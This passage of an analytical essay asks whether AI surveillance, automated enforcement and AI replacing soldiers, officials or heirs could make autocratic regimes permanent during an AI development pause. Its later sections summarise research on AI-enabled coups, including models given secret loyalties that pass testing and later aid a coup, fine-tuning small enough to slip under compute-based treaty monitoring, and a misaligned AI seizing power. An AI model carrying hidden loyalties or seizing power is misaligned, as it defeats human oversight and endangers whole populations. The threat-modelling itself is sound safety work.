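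Such miscalculation may be common. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a study of every transition to democracy since 1800, found that theories in which rulers deliberately share or surrender power can help explain at most about a third of them. The study's subtitle attributes transitions to "the errors of autocrats". A ruler with better advice might make fewer errors. In five of the sixteen communist states that existed in 1988, the old regime survived the upheaval that destroyed the Soviet Union and was still in power in 2010.

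### Iran in 2026

Iran's rulers have recently faced most of these dangers at once. Protests over rising prices and a collapsing currency began on 28 December 2025 and grew into a challenge to clerical rule. The authorities killed thousands of protesters. On 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Eight days later, senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, but Mojtaba has not appeared in public since, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026).

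Maddie Ali (2026), in *How is the Iranian regime still standing?*, attributes the Islamic Republic's survival largely to the unity of its security forces, but also to institutions that kept working and an opposition that could not coordinate. This is only one case, but it fits Chenoweth's view that revolts succeed through defections.

Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a group of six men, most with military careers behind them, who now make Iran's biggest decisions. If commanders have replaced clerics in choosing leaders and policies, political scientists may one day conclude that one Iranian autocracy gave way to another in 2026 without anyone overthrowing it.

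### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Caplan's argument is about totalitarian states, which try to remake human nature through terror, propaganda and control of the economy. Ordinary dictatorships are less ambitious and have lasted longer. He asks whether the main totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck, and concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

The great weakness of entrenched regimes was succession. Such a regime needs each generation of leaders to be as committed as the last. But as long as freer countries exist, senior officials can see that people there are richer and happier, and some officials lose faith. A regime can keep its future leaders ignorant of this by shutting out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But that also shuts out new ideas, so the regime falls behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers can remove it at little risk.

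A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate indefinitely without a rival overtaking it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, though one of them might eventually liberalise and make the others look bad by comparison.

Technology could solve the problem of succession too. Caplan expected little from better surveillance, because the later Soviet Union already kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw secret sceptics inside the party as a bigger threat to such regimes. Brain scans might expose them, drugs might make people docile, and genetic screening or engineering might prevent independent-minded people from being born. Life extension would remove the need for an heir. Caplan did not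 include AI among these technologies. Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the others, but Caplan thought modern communications would make it very hard for a country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

Caplan put a number on the danger. The event in question is that "a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1000 years" and then "last for a 1000 years or more". Caplan's "unconditional probability" for this is 5 per cent. It changes under four conditions:

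- If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate but parents remain free to decide how to use it, the probability falls to 3 per cent.
- With the same technology and extensive government regulation, it rises to 10 per cent.
- If the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, it falls to 0.1 per cent.
- If the number of countries falls to one, it rises to 25 per cent.

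Caplan admits that these are guesses, and they do not quite fit the rest of the chapter. If a single world state would have a 25 per cent chance of becoming lastingly totalitarian, an overall figure of 5 per cent implies at most a 20 per cent chance that such a state ever forms. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Caplan may have pictured a world government under which separate countries still exist on paper. If not, either the 5 per cent is too low or "likely" is too strong.

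The figure also covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.15 per cent for a thirty-year pause. The risk during a pause could be higher than average, however, because the estimates depend far more on political unity than on genetics, and a worldwide pause would need some central authority. Caplan warned in a 2008 post for the economics site Econlib that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could lead to a greater one. But he concedes in the chapter that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Advocates of a pause believe that humanity is in roughly that position.

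### What a tenfold gain in durability would mean

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. About 226 of the regimes that Geddes and colleagues catalogued had ended by 2010, over a combined 4,587 years of autocratic rule, which gives an average chance of ending of about 5 per cent a year. A slightly more durable regime, with a 4 per cent chance of ending each year, would have a 0.96^100, or about 1.7 per cent, chance of lasting a century.

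If AI cut this regime's annual hazard tenfold, to 0.4 per cent, its chance of lasting a century would rise to about 67 per cent, which would be a disaster for the people living under it. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be under 2 per cent. To have even odds of lasting that long, it would need an annual hazard of about one in 1,400, nearly sixty times lower than the original. A regime whose hazard kept falling could have better odds.

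History offers almost no evidence on whether any regime could get its annual risk of falling below one in a thousand. To be 95 per cent confident that some type of regime had done so, a researcher would have to observe about 3,000 combined years of such rule without a single fall. That is nearly two-thirds of all the autocratic rule, of every type, that Geddes and colleagues recorded. No totalitarian world government has ever existed. Every regime in the data had foreign rivals, a ruler who would eventually die, and soldiers who could refuse an order, so the data cannot show what would happen if one of those conditions disappeared.

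## Does AI surveillance make regimes harder to remove?

AI surveillance may stop a revolt before soldiers have to decide whether to shoot, though it cannot eliminate foreign rivals or keep a ruler alive. A revolt needs unhappy people to discover that others feel the same and agree on a time and place to act. Governments have always tried to prevent this, and it used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*). Even so, they gathered more information than their analysts could process (Weber, 2025, *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*), but AI can now do much of the reading.

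### How surveillance can stop a protest

A government first has to collect data. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and more mobile phones than people. Combining the data has been harder, because cities and provinces bought incompatible systems. Weber reports that the authorities can now monitor two regions with 283 million people, a fifth of China's population, on two screens.

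Software then has to identify people. Face recognition matches a passer-by to a photograph on file, and language models let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a description such as "a person in a green hoodie". Once officials can connect a face to a phone and a bank account, they can try to predict who will cause trouble. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities use biometric data, phone tracking and AI-generated risk scores against the Uyghur population, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026).

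Censorship stops people unhappy with a regime from finding each other. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how a user of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

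If people expect all this, many will never try to protest. Bencherif points out in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that the organisers of a Sunday protest may call it off themselves if the police identify them on Saturday. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model in which a government and its opponents each act on what they expect the other to do. In the model, better technology leads the government to put more effort into this kind of prevention.

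### Police purchases and unrest in China

The strongest evidence that surveillance reduces unrest comes from China, though the face recognition studied predates the era of large language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies.

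Local police bought more AI after unrest, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain influence whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture (the level of government below a province). They tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

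In prefectures where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of the weather was a quarter smaller. With a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology. Police departments that acquired AI also hired fewer people a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

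The purchases also helped the AI industry. Within two years of its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. This cycle could continue during a pause, because a pause would leave face recognition in use.

However, these results concern local unrest, not whether the regime survives. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats. None came close to toppling the Communist Party. Prefectures also don't acquire police AI at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

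Other research supports the finding that cameras do little by themselves. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that both human and digital surveillance reduce protests in China, but that only human surveillance makes complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Human agents know their neighbourhoods and calm people down by promising that someone will look into the problem. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they did not separate cameras, which work by being visible, from algorithms, which help the authorities identify people and intervene.

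Deterrence may also wear off. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two Chinese surveillance projects that happened to start around the time of national social surveys. People complied markedly more when the surveillance was new, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and revised their view of how risky disobedience was. Strengthening the surveillance did not restore the initial effect. Chen and Zhan also ran survey experiments with more than 2,000 people (*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*). Most respondents accepted cameras in public places, but support fell sharply when the monitoring extended to smartphones.

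A government may gain more from surveillance that people like. If surveillance makes the streets safer, the regime may last longer because fewer people want to remove it. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and that people there were more satisfied with the government.

### What newer AI has added

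Police in China now have much more capable AI than they had in 2019. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and carries out decisions, whereas earlier systems only recommended them. The cities of Yichang and Wuyishan were the first to get it. Weber imagines that after a protest, such a system could identify everyone who attended, bar them from public transport for two days and send their friends warnings to avoid them. Weber does not report any city doing this, and Chinese police still follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

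Good surveillance doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In autumn 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for fun. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks with drones and cameras, but they let them continue until bicycles clogged the highway, then abruptly banned them. The rides were harmless, but Weber thinks the episode exposed a weakness that could matter more in a crisis.

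According to Carrozza and colleagues, the China Dissent Monitor has found that incidents of public dissent have kept rising while digital control has tightened. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. This is evidence against total control, but it doesn't show that surveillance is useless, since there might have been far more dissent without it. A government can also tolerate thousands of small protests as long as they stay separate.

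Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the biggest difference in countries that are only now becoming more autocratic. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees and networks of informers before it added AI, but a government without them can buy cameras and software as a package, and many are doing so. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) summarises a report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, on eleven countries including Algeria and Zimbabwe. Bencherif writes that the eleven governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria.

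The institute's researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime in the African cities they examined. The cameras were concentrated where opposition parties organise and where people had protested before, which is good evidence that the governments want to curb opposition and protest. It is less clear whether the cameras achieve this. The report describes a chilling effect on journalists and ordinary citizens, but nobody has measured the effect on protest in Lagos or Harare, as Beraja and colleagues did for Chinese prefectures.

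### The calibration dilemma

A regime that uses software to predict dissent has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also causes more false alarms. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can never remove it.

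Much of their argument depends on serious opponents being rare. Suppose a country has a billion adults, 10,000 of whom are organising against the government, and a test flags 99 per cent of organisers and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. The test will flag 9,900 organisers and miss 100. It will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10 million people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is an organiser.

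At an hour per name, the list would take ten million hours, which is about a year's work for 5,000 officers. A large state could do that once but not every week, and an hour may not be enough to tell an organiser from someone who often complains.

But language models could do this work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that state surveillance systems already perform several tasks these models do well, such as classifying text and mapping social networks. OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitors social media. If a model could review one person's file for ten cents, reviewing all ten million would cost a million dollars. China spent the equivalent of $198.5 billion on internal security in 2019, according to a Taiwanese estimate that Law cites.

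How much the extra checks would help depends on whether they repeat the first test's mistakes:

| Checks | Organisers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 99% accurate | 9,900 | 10 million |
| Two such tests with unrelated errors | 9,801 | 100,000 |
| Three such tests with unrelated errors | 9,703 | 1,000 |
| Two tests, the second clearing only 80% of the false alarms | 9,801 | 2 million |

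If the errors in the three tests were unrelated, about nine in ten of the people still on the list would be organisers, but the errors will often be related. If the first program flags a student because she shares a flat with an activist, a language model that reads the same messages will probably flag her too. New evidence would help more than rereading the old evidence, and it is far easier to collect on ten million people than on a billion.

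Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of processing power can stop false alarms from outnumbering real detections when organisers are rare. This is true only if the error rate stays fixed, and cheap second checks could lower it a great deal. Floods of false alarms are therefore not inevitable, although each extra check would also miss a few real organisers.

Their other arguments hold up better. Citizens who know what the authorities are looking for invent slang or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on past dissidents may miss new ones. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, adds that the more a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples its censorship software has to learn from. Posts from foreign platforms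 only partly fill this gap, because people inside China use different coded language. Chinese censors therefore still use human reviewers for ambiguous cases.

Prediction also lacks feedback that no language model can supply. Police who detain someone before a protest never learn whether that person would have organised one, whereas a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can improve its forecasts. In Bencherif's account, the alarm is treated as proof of guilt. Such a system could be wrong for years without anyone in government knowing.

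This applies less to people the police already suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for finding a known person or sorting leads for human officers. It may be enough for a regime to identify the people who attend the first small protest and keep them from attending a second, without predicting which of a billion people will become organisers.

### The protests against zero-COVID

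Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's attempt to eliminate COVID-19. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns using a health code that assigned each person a colour, typically green, yellow or red. The wrong colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to protest over their frozen savings.

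In October 2022 a protester hung banners from a bridge in Beijing calling for elections and for Xi's removal. On 24 November ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many blamed the COVID lockdown. People demonstrated in several cities, with the largest crowds in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. They held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to look for. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of COVID rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

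Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a government tightens control too far, provokes a backlash and suddenly relaxes it. The case shows that a heavily monitored population can still protest in many places at once and force a major policy change. It also shows that automated control can give millions of strangers the same grievance.

But it fits their theory imperfectly. The health code sorted people by their risk of infection rather than their risk of rebellion, and much of the anger was about lockdowns that people would have hated even without the software. The outcome also counts against reading the protests as a sign of fragility, because the party gave way on the policy, punished some of the people who had demanded the change, and stayed in power. Being able to retreat like that may well help a government last longer.

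After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's authorities installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the regime survived those protests through extreme violence, not technology.

They also warn rulers against believing their own propaganda. Much of AI's power over a population comes from the belief that it sees everything, and people who believe this hide their real opinions. The ruler then mistakes their fear for support. If the system fails in public, people can quickly lose their fear, and the ruler may not have known how many of them opposed the regime.

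### Could surveillance freeze a democracy?

AI surveillance might prevent social progress even in a country where nobody seizes power. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue in their July 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, that reforms often begin with people breaking the law and getting away with it. Same-sex relationships, for example, were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over decades, people who had them anyway helped change public opinion, and legislators then changed the law. Recreational marijuana followed a similar path. Schneier and Penney expect AI to let governments detect almost any offence and impose a fine immediately. They argue that social progress becomes impossible if nobody can break a bad law for long enough to show that it is bad.

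In this unusual kind of lock-in, elections could continue and governments could change, but the laws and customs of one period would become much harder to revise. It would not require superintelligence, so a pause would not prevent it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) observes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that surveillance is also expanding outside authoritarian states.

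Perfect enforcement would not make reform impossible, however. People can argue for a reform without breaking the law, and voters can see what happened in countries that have already changed their rules. Perfect enforcement might even hasten some reforms. If every driver got a fine for every minor offence, voters would soon demand different traffic laws. The argument that enforcement blocks reform is much stronger for offences that only an unpopular minority commits, because enforcement would never affect most voters and the minority would have no safe way to win them over.

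In Chen and Zhan's study, compliance faded partly because people lowered their estimate of the risk. Instant fines would give them no reason to do that, so the finding may not apply to the automatic enforcement that Schneier and Penney describe. Much depends on whether legislatures choose such enforcement. Schneier and Penney recommend bans on face recognition and stronger privacy laws, and citizens of a democracy can still vote for both.

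### Do regimes with more digital control last longer?

Weber writes that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than those that do not, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Frantz and colleagues studied autocracies from 2001 to 2017, using experts' ratings of six practices. These included monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, but not face recognition.

A one-unit rise on the digital repression scale, slightly more than a standard deviation, reduced the chance of a protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. When regimes used more digital repression, they also used more torture and political killing, perhaps because they had a better idea of whom to target.

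The results for survival were mixed. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7 per cent. But this result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Frantz and colleagues also found no significant change in a particular regime's risk of falling as it increased its digital repression. Regimes that are already secure may be better able to afford digital control, and the Chinese Communist Party had been in power for half a century before it built any.

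If the more favourable estimate is right and digital repression cuts the annual hazard from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent, a regime's chance of outlasting a thirty-year pause would rise from 32 to 48 per cent. That would greatly benefit its ruler and seriously harm everyone else, but the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about one in 35 billion.

Most of this research also concerns ordinary citizens, as Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, although insiders are the greater threat to most rulers. Software that prevents protests does not stop a general from plotting a coup. Whether AI could also control the people who run the state is a separate question.

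Surveillance systems can also outlast the people who bought them. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a government has connected face recognition to a national identity database, the system is difficult to remove, whoever is in power. In March 2026, after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* reported that Venezuela's surveillance infrastructure was still fully operational. A new autocrat could start with the old one's tools, so surveillance might prolong autocracy in a country even if it does little to keep any one regime in power.

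The record is far too short to show whether surveillance could make a regime permanent. It would take about 3,000 years of rule without a fall, added up across regimes, to show that the yearly chance of falling had dropped below one in a thousand. Frantz and colleagues' data cover about 1,080 years of rule, during which 41 regimes fell. The data also end in 2017, before any police force had a language model that could read everyone's messages.

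## Can AI replace the soldiers, officials and heirs on whom a ruler depends?

Nobody can run a dictatorship alone. Even if software identifies every dissident in a city, someone still has to arrest them, guard them and decide whether to shoot if a crowd comes to free them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak an order, and a successor can undo a ruler's work. For a regime to last indefinitely, AI would have to remove all of these weaknesses. During a pause, it would have to do this without becoming much more capable than it is now.

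### Why seeing is not enforcing

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran's crackdown in January 2026 fits this argument, because the regime needed men who would fire live ammunition at crowds. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, they included foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

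Rulers have long hired foreigners as soldiers and police because foreigners have no relatives in the crowd and no allies in rival factions. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Seva Gunitsky, 2026) gives modern examples. Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to build a foreign battalion for putting down revolts.

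Rulers can also choose subordinates for loyalty rather than talent, because a general who wins wars is well placed to stage a coup. The state then governs badly, which may be happening in China now. *Το υψηλό κόστος της πολιτικής παράνοιας* (2026), a commentary in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that about 29 of China's 42 senior military leaders have lost their posts since 2023. Two more top generals have since lost theirs, leaving the army with almost no senior officers who have real combat experience. The official reason is corruption, but the commentary attributes the removals to Xi Jinping's paranoia. If that is right, Xi still fears his own generals despite having 700 million surveillance cameras.

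### Watching officials or doing without them

Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue in Foreign Affairs that autocrats can use AI to avoid choosing between loyal and competent subordinates, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

Rulers could still use AI to watch soldiers, officials and heirs during a pause. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* includes the suggestion that automated surveillance could spare governments from relying on human watchers with their own motives. Maria Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is concerned about democracies too. Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. AI can merge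 records from separate systems, which lets an illiberal leader find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

But officials can resist, and a ruler who needs them cannot simply ignore their objections. In 2019, local governments in China began rolling back Zero Trust, a system that monitored bureaucrats, under pressure from the bureaucrats themselves.

Nobody has measured whether such monitoring prevents coups. Bank records reveal theft more readily than disloyalty, and a general who has told no one about a plot leaves little evidence. But plotters, like protest organisers, have to find others who agree with them without alerting anyone loyal to the ruler. If any officer's phone might be monitored, even a cautious first conversation becomes dangerous. Close monitoring may therefore reduce the risk of a coup considerably, even if it never identifies a plotter in advance.

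In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, but much of a government's work consists of reading files and applying rules to them, which today's models can often do. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT, Margarita Simonyan, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist. An artificial anchor will not protest on air the way Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022, when she walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

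### The people who run the machines

A ruler who automates the bureaucracy still needs people to build, maintain and retrain the AI. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes removed them. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so during a rebellion they could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at a critical moment. Russia's government seems aware of how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service.

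Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI, so they also depend on foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, which gives the US government some leverage over it. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June.

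Gunitsky concludes that dependence on people never disappears and only moves to a different group. This is probably true of today's AI, but a smaller group may be much easier to control. A ruler can pay a hundred engineers lavishly and watch them constantly, which is impossible with a hundred thousand soldiers. Two teams could run separate systems, so that an alert missing from one would still appear in the other. A long pause could also help the ruler, because if models stop changing, the regime has years to train spare engineers and learn how its systems fail. But each member of a small group matters more, and a few people can conspire more easily than an army.

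A ruler can also lose power without a coup. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe "chancellorization", in which the ruler keeps formal authority while the capacity to govern moves to whoever handles the administration. AI makes this easier if the ruler sees only what the system presents and cannot check it independently. Failures may then be harder to see but just as likely. A ruler in this position has not secured permanent power, but the public may be no freer, because officials and engineers could keep the system going for their own benefit, with the ruler as a figurehead.

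### What an AI-enabled coup would require

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument that AI could make human supporters unnecessary. It starts from the historical claim that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discusses military coups and executive coups (also called self-coups). A general needs troops who will follow, and a president needs officials who will carry out unlawful orders. If either could use AI instead, a very small group could take over even an established democracy.

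The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every test and later join a coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers.

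Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about AI that is more broadly capable than people. A pause begun now would try to stop development before or soon after that point, but the three mechanisms do not depend on it equally:

| Mechanism | What it requires | Could it work during a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI replaces people | AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials | In much office work, yes; in controlling streets and prisons, only with far better robots |
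| Secret loyalties | AI with a hidden aim that testers fail to find | In a limited form, probably |
| Exclusive access | AI far better than the experts and AI that others have | Only if someone keeps a much stronger model or develops one illegally |

Secret loyalties may need the least advanced AI. A hidden instruction to ignore one general's troop movements is far simpler than a plan for a robot army to take a capital. Training a model to follow such an instruction also takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, so retraining it on 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is about 1/450 of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues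 would require approval for a training run, so inspectors who monitored only the amount of compute would miss it.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems threaten a ruler as much as anyone else, because the people who build and run the ruler's systems are best placed to insert them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share access among several parties. A pause would give governments and companies more time to adopt these safeguards before AI can replace an army.

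A pause would do most to prevent AI from completely replacing a ruler's human supporters, and complete replacement would matter most for making power permanent. But a ruler can also benefit from partial replacement. Suppose a ruler has 15,000 soldiers and needs 10,000 of them to obey in order to hold the capital. The ruler loses control if more than a third refuse. If machines do half the work, only 5,000 soldiers need to obey, so the ruler loses control only if more than two-thirds refuse. The last-mile problem can therefore become less serious long before it disappears. The calculation assumes that the machines keep working and that soldiers who change sides do not take them.

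### Can machines supply the force?

The US military already uses AI to speed up decisions about force. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools had cut some information-processing tasks in the war against Iran from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The researcher Eva-Nour Repussard, in an article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Election Deniers Are in Retreat*, replies that the important question is whether this human involvement is meaningful or only nominal.

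The distinction also matters when a regime faces a revolt. A soldier in front of a crowd can see that the people in it are unarmed, but an operator in a distant control room may see only a list of targets and have a few seconds to approve each one. The operator can refuse but has little reason to. Remote control also reduces the number of people who have to obey. If one operator could supervise fifty armed drones, two hundred operators could direct ten thousand of them. Requiring a human to approve every strike therefore restrains a ruler much less than relying on an army of conscripts does.

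Police robots that can use force raise the same problem inside a country. In 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot that officers controlled remotely. That year the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh predicted in *Policing Police Robots* that policing would borrow from advances in military robotics. Replacing riot police is harder than killing one cornered man, because robots would have to make arrests, search buildings and guard prisoners. They would also need repairs and fuel or electricity while people tried to sabotage them. Drones can kill people in a crowd, but they can't do these other jobs, which no government has yet handed over to machines.

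Robots might improve during a pause, because the draft treaty would let engineers keep improving motors, batteries and factories while using existing models. Whether those models could control thousands of robots in a hostile city is uncertain. Fable has succeeded with a simulated two-armed robot, but policing a riot is much harder. Anyone who expects a pause to keep rulers dependent on human soldiers and police should therefore want limits on armed robots as well as on training.

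*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Tokson, 2025) proposes a legal limit on the use of force by AI systems in policing. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and American courts use it to judge whether police used too much force. Tokson wants judges to consider whether a human took part in the encounter, whether civilians have meaningful oversight of the programme, and how dangerous it would be to let AI systems monopolise force in a jurisdiction. The self-defence justification for police shootings is also weaker for a robot, which has no life to protect.

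In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), Tokson warns that AI law enforcement may be pushing democracies toward authoritarianism. Court rulings on AI law enforcement would do little against a dictator who ignores judges, but they could matter a great deal earlier, because a president who attempts an executive coup has to work with the existing police force. If most of its officers are human, the president needs their consent.

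### Will the heirs keep the founder's aims?

Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow will die. When dictators have died in office, their regimes have usually survived, and parties and monarchies have passed on power for generations without AI. But they could not guarantee that heirs would share the founder's goals, as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping showed.

Suppose each new ruler has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the founder's aims and each reign lasts twenty years. A thirty-year pause would include one or two successions, so the aims would probably survive it. A thousand-year pause would include about fifty, and the chance that all fifty heirs kept the aims would be about one in 200. For an even chance, each heir would need to be 98.6 per cent likely to keep them. Even a small chance of departure at each succession therefore matters over long periods, although this calculation ignores the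 possibility that a later ruler might restore the founder's aims.

Life extension would reduce the number of successions. If each reign lasted 200 years, there would be only about five successions in a thousand years, and the chance that every heir stayed faithful would rise to 59 per cent. But a ruler who does not age can still lose power. With a 1 per cent chance of overthrow each year, only 13 per cent of rulers would last 200 years. Accidents would also kill some of them, and others might change their minds. Nobody has found a way to make people live nearly long enough for such a reign. Research on ageing could continue during a pause that left narrow AI available for medicine, though perhaps more slowly than with superintelligence.

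Reliable lie detection would help a ruler choose heirs. The false alarms that make it hard to find dissidents among a billion people are a smaller problem here, because there are few candidates. Imagine twenty possible successors, half of whom secretly want reform. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time would pass nine of the ten loyal candidates and one of the ten reformers, so an heir chosen at random from those who passed would be loyal nine times out of ten. That is a large improvement, but 90 per cent reliability at each succession is still too low to last a thousand years. The test also detects only what candidates believe now, and a sincere believer may think differently after ten years in office. Finally, the ruler couldn't be sure that whoever ran the test reported the results honestly.

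No such test exists today. Building one might depend more on better brain measurements than on larger AI models, in which case limiting training runs might not stop it.

The most ambitious remedy is AI that preserves the founder's values. Engineers could already build a weak version by training a model on the founder's speeches and decisions. Later officials could ask it what the founder would have wanted, but successors could ignore its advice, retrain it or switch it off. It would have about as much power as a sacred text, which can influence people for centuries while each generation reinterprets it.

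An AI could bind the founder's successors only if it had real control over appointments, money or weapons and nobody could change it. It would also have to apply the founder's aims correctly to situations the founder never imagined. Today's methods cannot guarantee this, and the founder could not correct mistakes after death. An online comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use humans to control it, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. The same would apply to a ruler who gave AI control over the succession.

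Of the three remedies, an AI heir depends most on advances that a pause would delay, especially if it must run a state without human help. But advocates of a pause want alignment research to continue, and a dictator could use that research to make an AI keep the dictator's aims. By the time superintelligence was safe to build, a loyal AI heir might be possible too.

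## Could companies gain permanent power during a pause?

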